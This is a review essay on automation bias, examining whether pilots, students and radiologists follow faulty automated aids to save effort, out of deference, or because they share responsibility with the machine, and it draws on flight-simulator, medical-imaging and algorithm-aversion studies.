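If the aided students were no longer watching the gauges closely, they should have had effort to spare, but Skitka found no sign of it. In a questionnaire after the flights, the two groups rated the tasks equally difficult and said they had tried equally hard. They also did about equally well at keeping the circle centered, the task where spare attention would have helped most. Skitka concluded that the aid had not freed enough of the students' mental resources to improve their tracking.

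This counts against the miser hypothesis, but less than it first seems to. The three questions about effort asked whether students had tried on every flight to track better, to respond faster to the triangles and to respond faster to the gauges. None asked how often they had looked at the gauges when no message told them to. A student who pressed each button as soon as the aid named it could truthfully say they had tried hard to be fast. Aided students also had more than 90 messages to read over the session, on an extra part of the screen, and reading them may have taken up whatever effort they saved on the gauges. If so, they shifted their effort from the gauges to the messages without reducing it.

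The students' beliefs about the aid are also puzzling. It reported 94% of events, and 94% of its directives were right, but the students' average estimates were about 81% and 82%. A belief that the aid was infallible therefore cannot explain why they followed it. But a miser who weighs effort against accuracy should not have followed it so readily either, because it seemed to be wrong nearly one time in five and they could check it with a glance across the screen.

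One possible explanation is that the students had little reason to care about being right, since they took part for course credit and their errors could not cause a real crash. They also gave their estimates at the end, after they had seen some of the failures, so they may have had a higher opinion of the aid earlier in the session.

Students who thought that more of the directives were wrong obeyed fewer of the wrong ones (a correlation of −0.44). In one passage Skitka writes the opposite, that the people who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but her table of correlations makes the direction clear. Someone saving effort would check more when the aid seemed worse, but so would someone who had simply lost trust in it. The effort students reported was not reliably related to either kind of error. Errors were most closely linked to the belief that the aid made students more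 accurate and the feeling that it had taken over responsibility, which fit the rival explanations at least as well as the cognitive miser one.

The experiment could not test the remaining two predictions, because looking at a gauge took the same small effort throughout and the consequences of a wrong response did not vary between flights. Skitka and her colleagues showed that people with an aid overlook things that people without one notice. Their results are compatible with the idea that people do this to save effort, but offer little evidence for it over the alternatives.

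### Fewer plans, and nothing left to search

Counting errors is an indirect way of finding out whether people have stopped looking for alternatives. In a 1994 study that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy observed the search itself. They asked pilots to plan a change of route during a flight, and gave some of them a poor plan that an automated aid had produced. Many of the pilots who received the plan explored fewer alternatives than pilots who did not, and were less likely, for example, to generate other flight plans on the screen. Mosier and Skitka's hypothesis predicts this result, which came from people who plan routes as part of their job, on a task where each further alternative takes work. The study doesn't show whether the pilots were trying to save effort, because a pilot who thought the computer's plan was good would also have had less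 reason to generate another.

An experiment by Dzindolet's own team is harder to explain as an attempt to save effort. Participants saw about 200 photographs of the terrain around Fort Sill, Oklahoma, for three-quarters of a second each. About half showed a soldier in some degree of camouflage. After each photograph, an automated aid indicated whether a soldier was present, and participants then took as long as they liked to give their own answer. Depending on the group, the aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Participants answered incorrectly 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues interpret this as misuse, which means relying too much on an automated aid.

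The photograph was gone by the time participants had to answer, so they could not check the aid's answer against it or against a gauge. Following the aid therefore saved them very little, at most the effort of thinking harder about a picture they half remembered. People can evidently be misled by a machine even when following it doesn't spare them a search for information.

The two error rates are also weak evidence of misuse. Anyone who gives an imperfect aid sensible weight will make more mistakes when it is wrong than when it is right. To show that people rely on an aid too much, a researcher needs to know how much they should rely on it. Skitka's students had a perfect source of information on the screen, so they never needed to accept a wrong directive, but Dzindolet's participants had only a glimpse to check the aid against.

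In related experiments, the same team showed the aid's verdict only after participants had committed to an answer. Participants then chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own answers or the aid's. Even among those who had just learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own. This is disuse, or relying on an aid too little. Dzindolet and colleagues infer that the bias toward the machine arises when its answer comes first. Their comparison can't establish that, because the participants' task also differed: in one experiment they decided what was in a photograph, and in the other they decided whose answers would earn them coupons. The results do rule out the idea that people simply hand work to a machine whenever they can, since choosing the aid's answers would have taken no effort and earned more coupons.

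### Are trained pilots any different?

Professionals often fail to check an automated aid, even though they have more experience and more at stake than students playing a flight game for course credit. The first evidence of this predates the term automation bias. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, put pilots in a simulator and gave them an engine emergency. Some used a paper checklist, and others used an electronic one that sensed the state of the aircraft. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the electronic checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other indicators in the cockpit contradicted it. Three-quarters of the pilots with the electronic checklist shut that engine down, compared with one-quarter of those with paper.

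A quarter of the pilots with a paper checklist also made the mistake. An engine emergency is confusing, and some pilots will pick the wrong engine even without a computer's advice. Among the pilots with the electronic checklist, its advice seems to account for about two-thirds of the mistakes. Those pilots had one more piece of information than the paper group, and it was false. Their higher error rate shows that the advice influenced them, but not that they had stopped reading their instruments.

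The 1998 study tested pilots of "glass cockpit" airliners, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. During one flight, the system that monitors the engines and alerts the crew falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although they had been reminded while preparing for the flights that five other indicators could confirm a fire.

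On a questionnaire after the flights, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. By their own standard, then, shutting it down was not the cautious choice, even though ignoring a real fire could be worse than losing the use of a good engine. Since they knew the right policy, ignorance is a poor explanation for their failure to follow it. Other possible explanations include haste, deference to the alert and reluctance to do the extra checking. Making pilots answerable for their performance did not significantly change it. This counts against the prediction that people look harder when accuracy matters more to them, although a simulator can only raise the stakes so far.

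Jovchevski and colleagues report that the more experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omission errors, in which they missed problems that the automation had not announced. They contrast this with a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues, in which wrong advice from an AI system made radiologists of all levels less accurate at reading mammograms, but the inexperienced were more likely to follow it. The two findings need not conflict, because novices may follow bad advice out of doubt in their own judgment, while experienced pilots may miss unannounced problems because the automation announced everything that mattered on years of earlier flights. Those flights are evidence that checking seldom turns anything up, so pilots who seem to be saving effort could be acting on what they have learned.

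Checking is also harder in an airliner than it was in Skitka's experiment. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) came to see most judgment errors in electronic cockpits as failures to notice that one displayed item does not fit with the rest. Early pilots judged their height and position by looking out of the window, and with practice could do it by intuition. In a modern cockpit, the individual readings are very accurate, but they are arranged in layers, and their meaning depends on the mode the system is in. A pilot has to reason step by step to find out whether they agree.

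Mosier's example is an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg. Investigators believed that the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The pilots appear to have had the system in a different mode, in which "−33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft flew into mountainous terrain at almost exactly that rate. The automation followed its settings, so a pilot could have caught the mistake only by noticing that the number, the mode and the planned approach did not fit together. On this account, pilots who miss an error may have looked at the display and failed to see what was wrong. If so, they fell short of what the task demanded, but we would need separate evidence that they were saving effort. Mosier's argument also suggests that checking can take a pilot considerable effort, though it took the students only a glance. If checking took little effort, the saved-effort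 explanation would not have much force.

In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing how they had reached their decisions were likely to recall cues that they had expected but that had not been there. A pilot who deliberately skips a check to save trouble should know that the check never happened, but a pilot who remembers a confirming sign believes that there was evidence. The false memory may have formed at the time of the alert, if the alert made the pilot expect other signs of fire and see them in ambiguous readings. Or it may have formed later, when the pilot had to give reasons for shutting down an engine and supplied the ones that a careful pilot would have had. Interviews after the flight cannot show which happened, because in both cases the pilot sincerely reports having seen something.

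## Do operators fail to check, or check and discount what they see?

An operator who makes a commission error without looking at the gauges may be taking a cognitive miser's shortcut. An operator who looks at the gauges but still believes the computer has made the effort to check, and seems to have a bias toward machines. If most commission errors happened in this second way, a wish to avoid searching could not explain them.

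Definitions of automation bias often fail to separate not checking from checking and discounting the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the bias as relying too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information", and names the human preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of it. But someone who discounts a gauge has usually read it, so the shortcut would have to come after checking.

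### Both readings in plain view

In three studies in her NASA report, Skitka tested for discounting by giving students the information they would otherwise have had to look for. The students read about an emergency in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. She told them what each source indicated and how often it was right, then asked what they would do. People with a bias toward machines should favor the computer even when they know the gauge readings. If people make commission errors because they don't check the gauges, the bias should disappear once they are given the readings.

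In the first scenario, 70 students imagined flying an airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, while Skitka varied the reliability of the computer and of the gauges, and the distance to the nearest airport. Each source was right 50%, 80% or 90% of the time (in some places her report gives the top figure as 99%). A choice that followed the computer scored +1 and one that followed the gauges scored −1. The computer was the more reliable source as often as the gauges were, so someone with no preference would average zero.

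The students averaged 0.01 in the airplane scenario, −0.01 in a scenario about a car (69 students), and 0.04 in one about a nuclear power plant (61 students). In all three, people were more likely to follow a source when it was more reliable. In the airplane scenario, when one source was more reliable, the great majority of choices went to it, whether the airport was near or far.

An average of zero can hide strong preferences in opposite directions. Scores in the airplane scenario clustered around +0.33 and −0.33, and Skitka inferred that some people systematically prefer computers and others gauges. But many students may have had a preference that they used only to break ties. The two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 choices, so a student who always followed the more reliable source and chose the computer in every tie would score 6/18, or +0.33. One who chose the gauges in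 every tie would score −0.33.

Skitka concluded that the commission errors in her flight experiments came from a "short-circuited analysis", in which people act before looking at the other evidence. She found this encouraging, because it should be easier to get people to look at a gauge than to stop them from disbelieving it.

She reached her conclusion by elimination, and it applies to real operators only if they would weigh the evidence as these students did. The students had nothing to lose and no aircraft to fly while they decided. They also saw each source's reliability as a percentage, so they had little to do but pick the larger number. A pilot has to estimate how far to trust each instrument, and a bias toward machines could affect that estimate. But Skitka's own flight experiment gives little sign of such a bias, since the students in it underestimated their aid's reliability.

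People can also follow a machine when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

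The radiologists had the mammogram on the screen throughout, but they had to interpret it, whereas Skitka had told her students what the gauges indicated. A radiologist who is unsure what a shadow means may take the machine's rating as a second opinion or use it to avoid interpreting the image, and the error rates are compatible with both.

### A preference for doing something

Both sources in the airplane scenario called for shutting down an engine, but in the other two scenarios only one source called for any action. Half of the students in the car scenario read that the car's computer had warned them to stop because there was no oil pressure, while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed the problem and the computer found nothing wrong. Students tended to side with whichever source implied that they should stop. Those in the nuclear scenario did much the same, averaging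 0.36 when the computer recommended an emergency shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges pointed to one. Both results reflect a preference for action rather than for a type of instrument, and the scenario's overall average was near zero because they canceled out.

The strength of this preference depended on the risks. Students favored stopping the car in a safe neighborhood but had no clear preference in a dangerous one. They were most inclined to shut down the reactor when leaving an overheated core running could release radioactivity.

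This complicates the flight experiments, where the aid's wrong directives usually called for an action and the gauge readings often implied that none was needed. Some of the students who obeyed may have been erring on the side of action, whatever they thought of the aid. That can't explain every commission error, because the aid sometimes named the wrong button for an event that did require a response.

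Skitka calls the preference a bias, since it led people to act on the less reliable source. But it can also be sensible. Suppose a car's computer is right 80% of the time and its gauges 90%, their mistakes are independent, and before either is consulted a fault is as likely as not. The computer now reports a fault and the gauges show none. The two possibilities have these relative weights:

fault: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

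no fault: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

The chance of a fault is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. The gauges are probably right, but with that much risk of wrecking the engine, a driver should still pull over if the street is safe. Following the more reliable source is best only when the two mistakes would be about equally bad. So a person who follows the less reliable machine may have read all the evidence and weighed it well.

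### Which readings did they open?

Recording what people look up is a more direct way to find out whether they check. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When part of the system failed, an alarm came on and an automated aid named the fault. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each stayed hidden until they clicked on it and then appeared for only ten seconds. The researchers logged every click, and had worked out beforehand which readings would confirm or rule out each diagnosis. Most faults required two to four readings, and the hardest also required trying a control action and watching its effect.

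The 56 students in the first experiment trained in one session of four and a half hours and passed a test on the procedures. Forty-two of them then worked with one of three versions of the aid. The researchers had warned them that it was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. The simplest version only diagnosed the fault, another also listed what to do about it, and the most automated one carried out the response once the student had confirmed it. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially difficult, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified it.

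Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 (61%) had opened all the readings they needed and seven had not. The miser hypothesis predicts that people will skip this search, so the behavior of those 11 is hard to explain with it.

The logs also recorded how long students spent on each reading. Those who caught the aid's mistake spent longer per reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it kept their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues took this as a sign that the students who missed the mistake had never registered the contradiction. But a student who saw the contradiction and dismissed it at once might also have kept that pace.

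Other parts of the data support the miser hypothesis, because students checked a little less when checking took more work. Skitka's flight experiment could not test this prediction. While the aid was working correctly, students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when checking took two readings and 93.1% when it took three or four. When they also had to try control actions, they completed 91.1% of the steps. For these hardest faults, students with the most automated aid checked the least, mainly because they skipped the control actions. Over time, students also stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential. Manzey and colleagues consider this an efficient way to search, because the students still opened nearly all of the essential readings.

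Unlike Skitka's students, those with an aid also reported that their workload fell, and the most automated version improved their performance on a second task, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute. Skipped checks may not explain these benefits, because the aid had taken over the diagnosis and, in the most automated version, much of the work of stabilizing the system.

### Looking without taking in

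To find out whether students had registered the evidence, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 engineering students, all using the most automated aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how the critical values compared. A student who had noticed the contradiction but discounted it should have been able to describe it.

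Of the eleven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened everything they needed and five had. Only one of those five could report the contradictory values, and that student couldn't clearly explain following the aid anyway. Three others said the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. The fifth could not recall how two of the readings compared.

Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect and compare it to inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain sight while attending to something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a well-known demonstration in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers inserted an image of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. The comparison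 is imperfect because the radiologists were not looking for gorillas, whereas Manzey's students had opened the readings whose values they failed to register.

Ordinary radiology errors are a closer parallel. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* distinguishes cases where a radiologist never examines the diseased area from cases where they examine it but don't recognize the disease. Similarly, in a 2007 simulator study by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens, pilots looked at the flight system's mode indicator and still made errors about which mode the system was in.

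Inattention may not fully explain why three students misremembered the nitrogen flow. They reported a normal flow, which is what they would have seen if the aid's diagnosis had been correct. The diagnosis may have led them to expect a normal reading and to see one. Or they may have filled in the value afterwards, as the pilots who remembered nonexistent signs of an engine fire may have done. Manzey's students had little time to reconstruct their reasons, but they had already committed themselves when they were questioned.

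Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked. This suggests that the questions were not too hard, although a contradiction is also easier to remember once noticed. The direct evidence that people look at readings without taking them in still comes from only four people.

Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to reject it. In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, Elin Bahner, Manzey and their colleagues found that commission errors came mostly from incomplete checking. The proportion evidently varies between experiments, but incomplete checking can't explain a substantial share of these errors. The experiments also offer little support for discounting. Only one student demonstrably knew about the contradiction and followed the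 aid, though no one questioned the 11 from the first experiment.

Operators sometimes don't have to search for evidence that an aid is wrong. In 2001, Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested pilots with aids that diagnosed ice on the wings or tail. When an aid was wrong, pilots tended to follow it even though they could feel contradictory cues in the motion of the aircraft. They may have failed to notice these cues or given them too little weight.

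### Following people's eyes

A click shows that someone opened a reading, but not that they looked at it for the ten seconds it was visible. Eye trackers record where people look and for how long. In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 54 people as they judged whether factual claims were true, with a passage of evidence beside each claim. Every participant judged four claims without advice, four with correct AI advice and four with incorrect AI advice.

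When the advice was correct, people looked at the evidence fewer times than they did without advice and rated the mental load slightly lower (3.18 versus 3.56 on a seven-point scale). Both results fit the idea that people are cognitive misers. But people looked at the evidence more when the advice was wrong than when it was right, so they must have read enough to notice a conflict, unless they already knew the answer or the advice was obviously implausible. Accuracy was 78% without advice, 77% with correct advice and 82% with incorrect advice, and these differences were not reliable.

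These participants seem to have saved effort mainly when it was safe. They had unusually good reasons to be careful, because half of the advice was wrong and the researchers asked after each piece whether it had seemed correct. Even so, wrong advice made them more confident in their decisions than no advice did. The averages don't show whether the people who followed wrong advice skipped the evidence or read it and were not swayed.

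Aids can make people search more. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze of three radiologists as they read 180 chest X-rays. Boxes on the images marked possible nodules, and the radiologists believed that an AI system had placed them. On X-rays with a correctly marked nodule, the radiologists spent 4.9 seconds longer with the boxes than without them, and their gaze covered about ten percentage points more of the lungs. All three read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so greater familiarity with the task may explain part of the difference.

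One of the three radiologists accepted eight of the 12 false boxes on X-rays without nodules, while the others accepted one each. This radiologist also searched the correctly marked images the least, typically spending about five seconds on an image and covering 53% of the lungs. The others typically took 13 to 15 seconds and covered at least 74%. The brief search looks like a shortcut that led to errors, but the machine had not caused it, since the same radiologist took only about four seconds without the boxes.

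Matsumoto and colleagues contrast their results with a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, in which AI support led readers to spend longer looking at lesions, search less of the breast overall, and become more accurate. A narrower search therefore doesn't by itself show that people are relying on a machine too much.

### Attention as the common cause

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a model that covers both skipped checks and checks in which people look at information without taking it in. The model links automation bias to complacency, or monitoring an automated system less closely than the situation requires. Researchers had mostly studied complacency in people who supervise an automated process, and automation bias in people who receive automated advice. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that both result largely from how people allocate attention.

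In the model, the operator's attitudes, the system's properties and the circumstances, including competing tasks, influence how much attention the operator gives to the raw evidence. With too little attention, the operator may leave a gauge unopened, or open it without processing the number. Either way, the operator loses track of what the system is doing. This has no visible consequences as long as the automation is right, so inattention can become a habit, which other researchers have called learned carelessness. When the automation fails and the operator notices, attention should return.

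The model explains more of Manzey's results than a skipped search does, because it covers both the students who opened every reading and those who did not. It does not cover the student who knew the contradictory values and followed the aid anyway, so Manzey and colleagues apply it to most kinds of automation bias but not all.

Their second experiment gave only partial support to the idea that carelessness grows with success. The aid gave some students a wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and others after 20. Among students who had not previously seen the aid fail, six of 22 in the first group accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with three of 22 in the second. Learned carelessness predicts the opposite, though this small difference could easily be due to chance. Students' trust rose as the aid kept succeeding, but they continued to open about the same share of the necessary readings.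 However, students worked with the aid for two hours at most, while pilots form their habits over years.

The model does not explain why attention moves away from the evidence, so operators may still be acting as cognitive misers and saving effort. An operator who checks less and suffers no harm is rewarded with less work. In that case, the miser hypothesis would supply the motive and the model would describe how it operates. Operators could save effort even when they look at a reading without taking it in, since clicking on it is easier than working out whether it fits the diagnosis. But attention can also lapse in someone who isn't trying to save effort. After a long run of correct diagnoses, a student may expect the next reading to agree with the aid and see agreement where there is none. Varying the reward for catching a mistake might have helped to separate these two explanations, but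 Manzey and colleagues did not do this. A larger reward should lead people who are saving effort to compare the readings more carefully, but it may have less effect on those who believe they have already compared them.

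## Is it saved effort, or trust and shared responsibility?

People may follow a machine for reasons other than saving effort. Mosier and Skitka proposed two such reasons in 1996, alongside the cognitive miser hypothesis. Their authority hypothesis is that operators rely on an automated aid because they regard it as the expert. Their diffused responsibility hypothesis is that operators treat the aid as a teammate, so they feel less responsible for the result and try less hard.

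The idea of diffused responsibility comes from research on social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for a common object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes, a task much like monitoring gauges. People loaf less when they think the group needs them. In 1982, Harkins and Petty asked people to think of uses for either a knife or a detached doorknob. Members of nine-person groups produced fewer ideas than people working alone when the object was a knife, but not when it was a doorknob, which made the task much harder.

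Suppose a cockpit computer reports an engine fire, and the pilot can check the report against other gauges. A pilot who is saving effort should check less if it takes several button presses to see those gauges. A pilot who defers to the computer as an expert should check more after seeing it fail, even though checking is no easier than before, and should also follow a computer more readily than an equally accurate colleague. Saving effort would not explain that preference for the computer, because either adviser's answer saves the same search. A pilot who is sharing responsibility should check more on learning that nobody else will catch a false alarm, however reliable the computer is.

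In practice, these influences are hard to separate. A pilot who trusts the computer expects to gain little from checking it, so even a small effort may discourage a check.

### Three explanations in one framework

Dzindolet and colleagues combined the three hypotheses in their Framework of Automation Use, written for the US Army Research Laboratory. They describe cognitive, social and motivational processes that together determine whether someone relies on an aid.

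The cognitive process is automation bias. When people see the aid's answer before making up their minds, they may adopt it outright or give it too much weight. This bias can only make people rely on the aid more, so Dzindolet and colleagues needed another explanation for why people sometimes ignore it.

Trust is the main social process in the framework. People compare how reliable the aid seems with how reliable they think they are. Both estimates can be wrong, because people tend to overrate their own ability and to expect too much of machines. In experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray in the early 1990s, participants ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days and could operate each of its three subsystems by hand or automatically. Their use of automation depended on how capable they thought it was relative to themselves. But they rarely switched a subsystem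 between modes during a session, even after failures, though switching was easy. A theory in which trust drops sharply after each failure would predict more switching.

Diffused responsibility is part of the motivational process. People work harder when they think their effort is needed, when good work is likely to bring a reward, and when the reward is worth more than the effort. Fatigue, boredom and other tasks make effort more burdensome, and Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to rely on automation more as that burden grows.

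The framework splits the miser hypothesis between two processes. The cognitive process is named after it, but the costs and rewards of effort fall under the motivational process, along with responsibility. If tired operators relied more on an aid, this would count as a motivational effect, even though it is what we would expect of a cognitive miser. So evidence for one of the framework's three processes isn't always evidence for the hypothesis that shares its name.

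The framework is also unclear about what happens when more is at stake. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that large rewards and penalties make people do the work themselves, which should reduce misuse and sometimes lead to disuse. They suggest that misuse may not occur in combat, and mention Gulf War soldiers who said they had turned off their automated systems. Yet they predict that larger rewards would have reduced disuse in their own experiments. A motivated person might well try harder to find the best source of answers, which could be the machine.

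### When is relying on an aid misuse?

When participants in the soldier experiment saw the automated detector's verdict before answering, they were wrong 27% of the time if it was wrong and 13% of the time if it was right. By treating this difference as evidence of misuse, Dzindolet and colleagues adopted the criterion

p(error | aid wrong) > p(error | aid right).

This criterion can count the better policy as misuse. Suppose a person working alone is right 75% of the time, an aid is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the person ignores the aid, their error rate is 25% whether the aid is right or wrong, so the criterion detects no misuse. If the person always follows the aid, their error rate is 100% when the aid is wrong and zero when it is right. That is the largest possible difference, but the person errs on 10% of all cases instead of 25%.

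The experiment's own figures suggest that some participants relied on the detector too little. They worked with a detector that was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and the pattern of errors did not depend on which one they had. If the average error rates held for those with the best detector, their overall error rate was

0.9 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.144, or about 14%.

If they had copied the detector, they would have been wrong 10% of the time. With the 60% detector, the same calculation gives an error rate of about 19%, far better than the 40% from copying it. These figures are approximate because Dzindolet and colleagues used a signal-detection method to calculate error rates rather than counting wrong answers. Even so, the same gap between 27% and 13% can appear when people rely too little on a good aid.

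A better test compares people's decisions with the best they could make from the information they have. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley compared people using a 93% reliable aid with seven statistical models of how a person and an aid might reach a joint decision. They note that people often do worse with such aids than they would if they combined their own judgment with the aid's in the best possible way. But people can fall short by trusting the aid too little as well as too much.

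### High expectations and refused help

The authority hypothesis depends on people thinking highly of machines, and they often do before using one. Dzindolet and her team told some participants that an automated detector would advise them on 200 photographs, and told others they would see a previous participant's answers. The researchers warned both groups that their adviser was not perfect. On average, participants expected about 14 errors from the machine and 46 from the person. Saved effort can't explain this difference, because nobody had started the task yet.

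Such expectations may not survive experience. Skitka's students gave their estimates after using an aid, and rated it as less reliable than it was.

High expectations of the machine also did not ensure that people would rely on it, since 81% turned down the more accurate detector's answers. In a similar 1999 study by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

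The cognitive miser account alone can't easily explain this disuse, because both choices took the same effort. Something besides effort must have influenced the participants' choice, though the result doesn't rule out that people save effort when they can. Deference to an expert can't explain it either, since these participants had just learned that the machine was the better judge.

In one experiment, 23% of participants wrote that they trusted the detector less than themselves. Others felt that they ought to rely on themselves, and one student thought it fairer to earn coupons through one's own performance. Moral reasons like these were more common when the adviser was a person: 44% of those participants gave one, compared with 17% of those whose adviser was a machine.

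Participants who refused the detector's help had also already committed to about 200 answers of their own, which may have made them reluctant to give those answers up. To test whether the order of the answers itself matters, researchers would have to ask everyone the same question and vary only when the advice appeared.

### Losing faith after a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people are especially reluctant to use a statistical model once they have seen it make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and used real application data to predict how past students had ranked among their classmates. The researchers had built a model from the same kind of data. Before the main task, some participants made 15 forecasts and learned how accurate they were, some saw the model's results, some did both,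 and some did neither.

Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1. Participants had to make all ten forecasts either way, so choosing the model didn't save them any work. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat their own forecasts.

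The pattern held when participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task on which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. People also judged the model's mistakes more harshly than human ones. In the admissions study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing a person's mistakes significantly reduced confidence in that person in only one of the four studies that tested this.

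This suggests that people can trust a machine a great deal and still lose that trust easily. Someone who expects near perfection may be disappointed by mistakes that would seem ordinary in a person. But feedback doesn't always drive people away. Dzindolet and two colleagues found in 2000 that telling participants about the detector's superior performance made them less likely to refuse its help.

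Dietvorst's participants saw the correct answer after every forecast, but an operator who follows a false alarm without checking may never learn it was false, and so has no reason to lose trust.

### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested whether people give more weight to advice when they think a machine produced it. They showed 202 people a photograph and asked them to guess the person's weight, which was 164 pounds. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. Half read that this figure was the average of earlier participants' guesses, and half read that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses.

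The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

A score of 0 means someone ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for advice from an algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore typically move to 152 on an algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's. The researchers found similar differences when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 versus 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 versus 0.26). They also asked 119 academics to predict the results for attraction, who on average expected people to favor the human advice.

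A wish to save effort can't explain the label's effect, because both groups received the same number and could use it equally easily. The result is good evidence that people can give advice extra weight just because it comes from a machine, as the authority hypothesis requires. It also shows that people don't necessarily discount a machine's advice when they receive it after giving their own answer.

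This result is not evidence that people trust machines too much. When people receive advice from one randomly chosen person, they should generally move their own estimate halfway toward it, for a score of 0.5. The advice about weight was the average of 415 people's guesses, so it deserved even more influence, but participants moved less than halfway toward it under either label.

Logg and colleagues point out that their findings conflict with Dietvorst's less than they seem to. In Dietvorst's control groups, who had not seen the model make mistakes, people chose the model more often than the human forecaster. Logg's team also found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was people's own answer rather than another person's. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

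### Aversion and appreciation in 2025 and 2026

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and their colleagues, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to try to work out when each reaction occurs. People preferred AI, by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, when they saw it as more capable than humans and thought the task did not call for personal treatment. When either condition was missing, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) lists fraud detection as a task where people tend to favor AI, and therapy and job interviews as cases where they resist it.

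*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a separate analysis of 440 results on consumers, found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. But the aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and had shrunk almost to nothing in the most recent years. The analysis by Qin's team found that people view robots more favorably than intangible algorithms, while the consumer analysis found that physical forms of AI such as robots get the most negative responses.

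The two reactions can also coexist within one group. In a 2025 paper, *In Praise of Computation*, people split about equally when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many moved toward the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not. In October 2026, *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* still described the research as ranging from aversion to appreciation.

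A warning system that diagnoses engine faults seems to meet both of Qin's conditions, since pilots probably regard it as capable and the job is impersonal. So the authority hypothesis is plausible in a cockpit. But most of this research tests whether people prefer a machine's judgment to a person's, and a pilot with that preference can still check the gauges.

### Does a machine share the responsibility?

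There is less direct evidence for the responsibility hypothesis. In Skitka's flight experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors. But they reported this feeling afterwards and may have inferred it from how much they had relied on the aid.

Skitka also tested whether a second person would help. She had 48 students fly the simulated aircraft alone and another 96 fly it in pairs, all with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring events, but pairs did not make significantly fewer omission or commission errors than students flying alone. Across all conditions, crews missed an average of 1.85 (31%) of the six events that the aid failed to report. If two people had each independently missed 31%, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time.

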